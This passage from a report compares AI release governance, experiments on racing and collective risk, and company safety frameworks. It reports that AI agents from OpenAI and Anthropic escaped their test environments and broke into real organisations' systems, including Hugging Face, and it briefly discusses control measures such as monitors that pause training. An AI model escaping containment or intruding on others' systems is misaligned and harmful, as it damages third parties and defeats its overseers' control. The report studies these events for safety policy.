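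Real developers probably fall between these extremes. In a simple model of this, all five rely on the same judgement in a fraction ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two developers' errors is then ρ. The chance that at least one errs is 0.1ρ + 0.41(1 − ρ), and the chance that all five err is 0.1ρ + 0.00001(1 − ρ).

| How the five developers decide | At least one wrong release | Five wrong releases | Expected number |
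|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with 10% error | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Same error rate, correlation 0.1 | 38% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Same error rate, correlation 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 0.5 |
| One shared judgement, 10% error | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| One shared judgement, 20% error | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| One shared judgement, 1% error | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Binding majority vote of five independent judgements | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.04 |
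| Common test with 10% error, then independent judgements | 4.1% | 0.0001% | 0.05 |

A correlation of just 0.1 between developers' errors makes a joint error about a thousand times more likely than under independence, while barely lowering the chance of at least one error. The multiple depends on how the correlation arises. If the developers' common error rate instead varies smoothly from one model to the next (a beta-binomial distribution), the same correlation makes a joint error about 60 times more likely.

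How accurate a shared judgement must be depends on which failure it is meant to prevent. It makes at least one wrong release less likely than independent decisions do if its error rate is below 41 per cent, so it could be four times as unreliable as each developer and still do better. It reduces the expected number of wrong releases only if its error rate is below 10 per cent. It makes five wrong releases less likely only if its error rate is below 0.001 per cent, which no safety test is likely to achieve.

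The last row of the table represents a common floor. Each developer's model must pass a common test, and the developer can still decide not to release it. If the test and the five developers' judgements err independently, this does better than separate decisions on all three measures. However, developers may check less carefully once a model has passed. Even if they all stopped checking, a wrong release would be less likely than under separate decisions, at 10 instead of 41 per cent. But a joint error becomes more likely than it was without the floor if each developer wrongly approves more than about 16 per cent of the harmful models that pass the test. The common test can also wrongly block a good model for all five developers at once, so a floor has some of the disadvantage of a veto.

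### Harms that need one failure and harms that need many

The harm determines which column of the table matters. Economists face a similar question with public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who contributes. They traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls the traditional case "total effort" and illustrates all three with a city's defences. These might depend on the combined work of the wall's builders, on the wall's lowest point or on the highest of several walls.

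Preventing the open release of a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem. Once one developer posts the weights, anyone can use the model even if the others show restraint, so the chance that at least one developer makes an error matters most. The same is true of preventing AI agents from escaping their test environments and attacking other companies, since a single escape is enough for an attack.

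Other agent failures are most harmful when they happen at the same time. If a hospital can switch from one developer's agents to another's, it loses service only when every system fails. Continuity is then a best-shot good, and the main threat is correlation between the systems. If users cannot switch, the harm grows roughly with the number of systems that fail, as in the total-effort case. A shared judgement would then change the average harm only if it changed the error rate, although simultaneous losses may be harder for a society to absorb.

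Defensive research is a best-shot good at the stage of discovery, since one success is enough. If five teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a way to detect a deceptive model, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all five pursue the same idea, the chance is 10 per cent. Separate research programmes are therefore valuable, although the same arithmetic makes separate release decisions dangerous. Applying the discovery is closer to a weakest-link problem, because even careless developers have to adopt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that aligning every frontier system, so that each did what people intended, would remove only one of several independent risks. People could still misuse such systems or gradually hand over too much power to them.

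Defensive work can also depend on restraint by other developers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of model releases, compares public release with early access for defenders, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It finds that the value of early access depends on how much more capable the new generation is than the last. If a second developer publicly released a comparable model, attackers would catch up, so the defenders' advantage depends on the least restrained developer with such a model.

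Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because anyone who shirks reduces the amount they receive themselves. They undersupply best-shot goods more, because each can wait for somebody else to make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Separate research programmes are therefore valuable, but developers may start too few of them on their own.

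When caution costs some developers much more than others, it is doubtful that they will supply enough of it on their own, although Hirshleifer's result might suggest that they will. Suppose that effort x leaves a failure probability of e^(−x), and that success is worth 1 to each developer. In Varian's equations, a developer stops adding effort when the failure probability falls to its own cost per unit of effort. If four developers have a cost of 0.1 and the fifth has a cost of 0.5, the fifth stops at a failure probability of 50 per cent. The others match it, because extra effort from them would change nothing. The best failure probability for the group as a whole equals the average cost, which is 18 per cent. Adding developers with varied costs makes such a system less reliable, because the newcomers may include one with an even higher cost.

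Without outside rules, 50 per cent effort is only the best stable outcome. Any lower level, down to none, is also stable if everyone expects it. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that the best outcome remains inefficient when participants know only their own costs. Varian's solution is a legal standard of due care, under which a party that falls short pays for the damage to others. The standard also gives everyone an obvious level of effort to settle on. This is a strong theoretical argument for a common minimum standard against weakest-link harms, provided that courts or regulators can observe how careful each developer was.

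### The case for variety, premise by premise

The theoretical case for variety starts from the idea that independent authorities are unlikely to all fail at once. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom illustrated this with fisheries in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. Suppose every change in fishing rules has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single agency governs a whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities each govern a part, the chance that the whole coast fails at once is one in 1,000.

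The chance that at least one part fails rises to 27 per cent. This trade-off is worthwhile for a coast because Ostrom assumes that the fisheries are relatively separable, so a collapse in one bay leaves fish in the others. AI harms are often not separable in this way. If any one authority allows the release of a dangerous open-weight model, the model becomes available everywhere. Her argument therefore applies best to harms that stay where they begin or that become severe only when several systems fail together.

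The next premise is that separate actors can learn by experiment. Ostrom argued that a single authority must try each change on all of its fisheries at once and then corrects mistakes slowly, whereas separate authorities can compare results. Their members also notice quickly when the catch shrinks. AI developers get similar feedback on frequent faults, such as users finding ways around a safeguard, but little on catastrophes, and the lessons of an experiment that ends in catastrophe come too late. Armstrong observed that rare extreme risks leave so little data that conclusions depend on each actor's assumptions. Separate actors would then reach many different opinions without finding out which is right.

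Ostrom's field evidence supports groups having different rules more than it supports groups having no rules. In one study she reports, 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had rules about who could fish. Those 33 tended to solve their problems better than the other 11, although no particular rule predicted success. In another study, of 43 irrigation systems, over 90 per cent of those that used various rules for admitting members were well maintained and had high compliance, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those that relied on land ownership alone. These are correlations, and the successful groups may have differed in other ways.

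Her examples of polycentric governance include something like a common floor. *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* describes how local groups of Maine lobster fishermen control their own territories while the state sets size limits and protects egg-bearing females. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s, the state threatened to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s compliance had improved and stocks had recovered. In Washington, state involvement in salmon management made it safe for each local group to conserve fish, because each group knew the others were doing so too.

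The third premise is that actors check one another, which requires both information and power. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe frontier AI as a polycentric system in which laboratories, governments, investors and the companies that use AI can each apply a different kind of pressure. For example, a fund can refuse to invest and a hospital can refuse to buy. But having many observers is a weak safeguard while the developer alone decides whether to release a system and outside evaluators cannot stop it.

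They propose starting small, with each laboratory publishing who can stop a release and how long independent checks take. They examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and report that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the rest. Most of these mechanisms are well known, though, so the list cannot show how many unilateral attempts failed. Three of the researchers also work on tools for the kind of review the group recommends. The group expects that lasting oversight will need binding law, with each sector adding its own detailed rules to a common minimum standard.

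### Whether developers err independently

A common-cause failure happens when several actors fail at once because they rely on the same method, supplier or assumption. Separate ownership does not prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a team that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the builders checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. Rival AI companies have separate managers and budgets, but they can all miss a danger if they test for it in the same way.

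The evidence on AI developers is thin but suggests some dependence between their decisions. Staff move between companies; Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race, had also trained models at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect outside supervisors to come partly from the same pool, since people able to do the work have often worked for a laboratory or will later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. If they choose the same organisation, its blind spots will affect both companies, although it could also carry lessons from one to the other.

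In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems from an environment run by an outside contractor. The search shows that one developer can learn from another's failure, but also that two leading developers had overlooked similar faults. Shared habits may explain this, but some faults are hard to see, and even developers with no contact would tend to miss the same ones.

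Independence matters for joint decisions too. Bostrom and colleagues note that a majority vote corrects bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A correlation of 0.1 doubles the error rate of the five-developer vote from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent.

None of this evidence measures the correlation between developers' errors. Developers could estimate it by having their safety teams separately judge the same models, some with deliberately hidden dangers, and counting how often two teams miss the same dangerous model. If each team misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 would raise this to 1.9 per cent. Two teams would need roughly a thousand dangerous test models to tell these rates apart reliably, so with a smaller test, developers could easily believe that their errors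 were independent when a joint failure was nearly twice as likely as they thought.

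## Experiments and simulation games

Formal models of AI races assume that developers weigh risks and rewards in particular ways. Experimenters can test these assumptions by giving people a simplified version of the developers' choice, with small sums of money at stake.

### A two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It paid 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe development. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least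 five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 61 points under the 10 per cent maximum, 27 under 60 per cent and 7 under 90 per cent.

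Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often under a 90 per cent maximum than under a 60 per cent one, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both maximums. Before the race, players had also picked a gamble in a separate task, and their choice there did not predict how they played.

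Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition after seeing these players' behaviour. Players in the new condition chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This is significantly higher than in the 60 per cent group in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the two groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the risk.

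### Copying and catching up

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to do what their opponent had just done. For players in an average race position who had chosen Safe in the last round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That increase in odds would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. For players who had themselves chosen Unsafe, the multiple was about 2.7, although the difference between the two multiples could be due to chance.

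The evidence that players took more risk when they were behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect of position depended on what both players had just done:

| Choices in the last round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe choice for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. The reversal after a player's own Unsafe choice may arise because Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant effect of position when they estimated a single effect for all situations.

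The evidence for copying is also weaker under the preregistered method, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. The multiple for a player who had chosen Safe falls from 1.8 to 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs who played aggressively throughout, although copying could have made them aggressive. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

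If developers copy one another, they are less independent than advocates of variety assume, even when each writes its own rules. One developer's shortcuts or caution could spread to the rest without any common doctrine. But the experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival.

The experiment's main limit is that only the winner faced the risk, so it does not test a shared catastrophe. Losing therefore protected a player. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that under the 90 per cent maximum, the only stable one was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and never faces the setback. A developer cannot escape a global catastrophe by coming second, and in the formal models this is why fear of such a catastrophe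 can fail to slow a race.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, replaced the human players with language models. Seven commercial models played the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time, and the human participants 56 per cent.

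The human players varied much more among themselves than the copies of most models did. Pham and colleagues clustered the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human players appeared in all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people hardly distinguished between 60 and 90 per cent.

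Seven models were also tested with different descriptions of the company's executive in the prompt. Changing the description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised their rates of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A rate measured without such a description is therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in a company that gave it instructions.

The races with three to five players used only two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these races do not test the prediction in many formal models that competitors are less careful when there are more of them.

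The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The seven commercial models may do better, but a plausible sequence of moves does not prove that they understood the game.

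The study therefore gives almost no information about how people or firms would behave in a race. It is more relevant to a future where companies let AI agents make such decisions. If several developers relied on copies of one model to judge risks, their choices might be much more alike than those of human managers, making a common-cause failure more likely.

### Games with a shared catastrophe

Economists and biologists who study climate change have designed experiments in which everyone suffers if the group does too little. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the best-known version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4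 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition.

Most groups missed the target, and even at a 90 per cent risk only about half reached it. The failures at lower risks are less surprising, given the payoffs. A player who contributed a fair share of €20 to a successful group kept €20. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €4 at a 90 per cent risk. Only the highest risk made reaching the target clearly worthwhile, so the failure of about half the groups there is more worrying. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, players did contribute more when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their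 members gave up money and could still lose the rest.

### Uncertainty about the threshold and about the damage

The players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment knew exactly how much they had to raise, but AI developers do not know at what capability a model becomes catastrophic, or how bad the catastrophe would be. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that when players knew where a dangerous threshold lay, the fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

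Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about a threshold's location it takes to make cooperation collapse. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, but in most conditions it was drawn at random from a known range after the students had bought their chips.

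If everyone else is doing their share, one more expensive chip costs a player €1 and pays back €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, the extra chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R, so it is worth €15/R. Buying it is therefore worthwhile only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. When R is below this limit, everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria, so players mainly need to trust one another. When R is above it, each player gains by cutting back even if all the others contribute in full.

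| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss, out of ten | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 with certainty, 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 with certainty, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Behaviour changed between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The groups that failed would have gained a lot by cooperating. Even with the widest range, each of the ten players would have ended up €14 better off if they had all bought every available chip than if nobody had bought any.

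The last column matters most for voluntary agreements. Before buying, players made public, non-binding declarations, proposing a target for the group and stating what they would contribute. Almost everyone kept their word when the threshold was known, but fewer than one player in five did when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

### Developers who disagree about where danger begins

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these experiments to AI developers, who have different beliefs about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond to it. He writes that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports this only for the location. Developers who broadly agree that a catastrophe would be terrible may be able to cooperate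 without agreeing on how terrible it would be, if they know which capability would cause it.

Mengesha blames the collapse on uncertainty about what others will do, and proposes a public registry in which developers, governments and infrastructure operators would file plans for specified emergencies. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory suggests that this would help only when uncertainty about the threshold is small. In that case participants lack only trust in one another, and knowing each other's plans can provide it. When uncertainty is large, a developer would gain by being less careful even if it knew its rivals would be careful. Mengesha also suggests that participants post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act when their own triggers are met. Unlike publishing plans, this would change their incentives.

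There is some evidence that talking helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made no difference to determined free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind.

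These results complicate the argument for a shared doctrine. Developers could agree to stop at a particular test score, but they still would not know where the danger lies. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could also agree on a target, but each member still had a reason to fall short of it. An agreed trigger therefore needs either better measurement of the danger or a penalty for ignoring the trigger. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an example of a penalty that worked.

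Warnings about a threshold have some value even when they are vague. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain than when it is known, but more than when there is no threshold. This suggests that developers who believe some dangerous capability level exists are likely to be more careful than those who expect risk to rise gradually, even if they don't know what the level is.

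A larger catastrophe might also make cooperation easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, it would be about 158 chips wide, and cooperation would be an equilibrium in every condition they tested. The harm from an AI catastrophe could be enormous compared with what developers would give up by being cautious, so they might cooperate despite great uncertainty. But Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary the loss in this experiment, and the size of the loss will not influence a developer that doesn't believe a catastrophe could happen.

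None of the players resembled that developer either, because they all knew the same range and odds. Other experimenters have hidden the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that in some of these studies groups did worse than when they knew the odds, and in others there was no significant difference. However, players who do not know the odds are all equally ignorant, while AI developers may be confident in opposing beliefs.

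The threshold games also understate how hard it is to prevent weakest-link harms, such as the open release of a dangerous model. Only the group's total counted in the games, so players could make up for a free rider by contributing more.

### Facilitated games

Players in laboratory experiments choose from a short menu of moves, while people in a facilitated game take on roles in an unfolding story and can try moves that no experimenter thought to offer. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI that dates from 2018. The game's designers wanted to explore plausible futures and make players aware of catastrophic and existential risks.

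The lessons came from the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement asked them structured questions about what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, and about how running the game had changed their views. Their answers are informed opinion based on many sessions of play, which is weaker evidence than a count of what happened under controlled conditions. All three ran the same game, so any agreement among them may come from impressions created by its design.

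The rules can also bias the results. If designers assume that racing is dangerous and write this into a game, players will find that racing is dangerous. A facilitator who decides what happens after an unexpected move can unintentionally push the story in the same direction. Repeating the game does not remove either influence, because both are present every time.

Facilitated games are therefore better at suggesting possibilities than at showing how likely they are. Facilitators might learn from a session that players interpret the same safety agreement in incompatible ways, which they could not learn from an experiment where players only choose between Safe and Unsafe. To find out whether a common minimum standard makes disaster less likely, facilitators would have to impose one on randomly chosen groups and let the others write their own rules. Neither the race experiment nor Barrett and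 Dannenberg's threshold games included that comparison.

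## Company safety frameworks compared

A comparison of companies' published safety frameworks shows how much of a doctrine they already share.

### How a framework works

A safety framework links each risk domain to a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision-maker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

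Each domain has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

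OpenAI tests its models for these abilities during development and before release. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, its leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of its board oversees the decision.

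The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, but it committed OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had worked them out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore had to settle the most important safeguards in its policy under time pressure, when it already had the model.

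### What the documents have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. By METR's lists, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all three elements. The South Korean company Naver had conditions for halting deployment, and Nvidia had conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability threshold in either policy.

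The companies' frameworks also cover different dangers. Meta's deals only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, includes insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not published one when METR compiled the index.

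METR recorded whether an element was present, which can conceal a lot. For example, its table lists cyber operations among the threats in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had not decided at what point that threat would require stronger safeguards.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI graded the same number of companies. They applied 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

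One argument for variety is that separate rule-setting works as a series of experiments. If so, companies should copy one another's successes. There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing domains. But the gap between 18 and 54 per cent suggests that most good practices don't spread beyond the companies that started them. The gap is widest in governance, where a company using all the best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor, yet the median score for having a dedicated risk officer is zero, and seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit.

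The companies also share some gaps. Most score near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and all score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will tolerate. The twelve companies could therefore all miss the same unfamiliar danger, a common-cause failure, even though they wrote their policies separately and share no doctrine.

These scores rate written policies, and a company may act more carefully than its policy requires or ignore the policy. Stelling and colleagues also used their judgement to score whether a commitment was present, without scoring how good it was. They took their criteria from a risk-management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was on their team, so a reader who rejects that proposal has little reason to accept the ranking. The scores do show that an outsider can predict little from the texts. Many companies write that they "may consider"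 a pause or will act "as appropriate", and such promises are hard to break.

### One cyber capability under three policies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would classify the same ability. Its main evidence comes from TLO, a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never finished the attack in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it twice in ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it six times.

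OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and restricted some uses to approved customers. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so it required nothing in response.

| Policy | What triggers action in cybersecurity | Class of a model like Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Ability to remove limits on the scale of attacks | High |
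| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Depends on the estimated harm |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No threshold | None |

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns consequences, while OpenAI's concerns what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model High if it can break into a company network, whether or not criminals get hold of it. Google DeepMind might place the same model below its threshold if it expected little additional harm. The two companies could agree on every test result and still classify the model differently.

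The comparison shows that the same kind of evidence created an obligation at one company but not at another. It does not show that Anthropic was careless with Mythos Preview, since Anthropic went on testing for cyber abilities and a company can add safeguards that its policy does not require. The results also do not reliably show that Mythos Preview was the stronger attacker. If the two models had been equally good, a difference at least as large as two successes against six would arise by chance about 17 per cent of the time.

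### Thresholds that change

Anthropic has no threshold for automated cyberattacks because it dropped the category in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 had described such attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. By April 2026 Anthropic was on version 3.2, which no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a biological threshold. Instead, the company commits to making a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the chance of an individual or small team causing a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues still used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in July 2026.

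OpenAI has also narrowed its policy in one area. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing and pointed out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to sway almost anyone.

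In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in a second framework, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it defines risk much more broadly than the older framework. Its risks include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of which risks count, though it still calls the older document the foundation of its approach.

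OpenAI began to rewrite the older framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that safeguards had to cover training as well as release, and set out some of the new rules. For instance, if automated monitors detect that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger is more precise than most in the published frameworks, and it applies to a model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

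On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

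Companies need to revise their frameworks because the technology changes so fast, and a common minimum standard that nobody could revise would soon be useless. But outsiders have difficulty telling whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and they recommend that companies publish change logs with reasons. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a change log, which let readers see how its treatment of persuasion had changed and debate the change.

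### Expected harm as a common unit

Thresholds that describe abilities and thresholds that describe consequences need a common unit before anyone can compare them. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year, N, by the probability that an attempt succeeds, P, and by the average harm from a success, h:

expected harm = N × P × h

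Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack with and without AI assistance, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences. In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year without AI assistance, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so the expected harm is $10 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected harm rises to $24 million, of which $14 million is due to the model. Anterola and colleagues also scale the result by how freely the developer releases the model.

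One analysis estimates that cybercrime would cost about $500 billion a year in a world without AI, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to any paying customer, would add about $68 billion a year. Its reference point is $1 billion, the level of damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's frontier AI law.

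The $68 billion estimate is much weaker than it looks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves, and they count no benefit from defenders who use the same models. About 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most advanced, so they also calculated the total without these attacks. That left about $18 billion from more skilled attackers.

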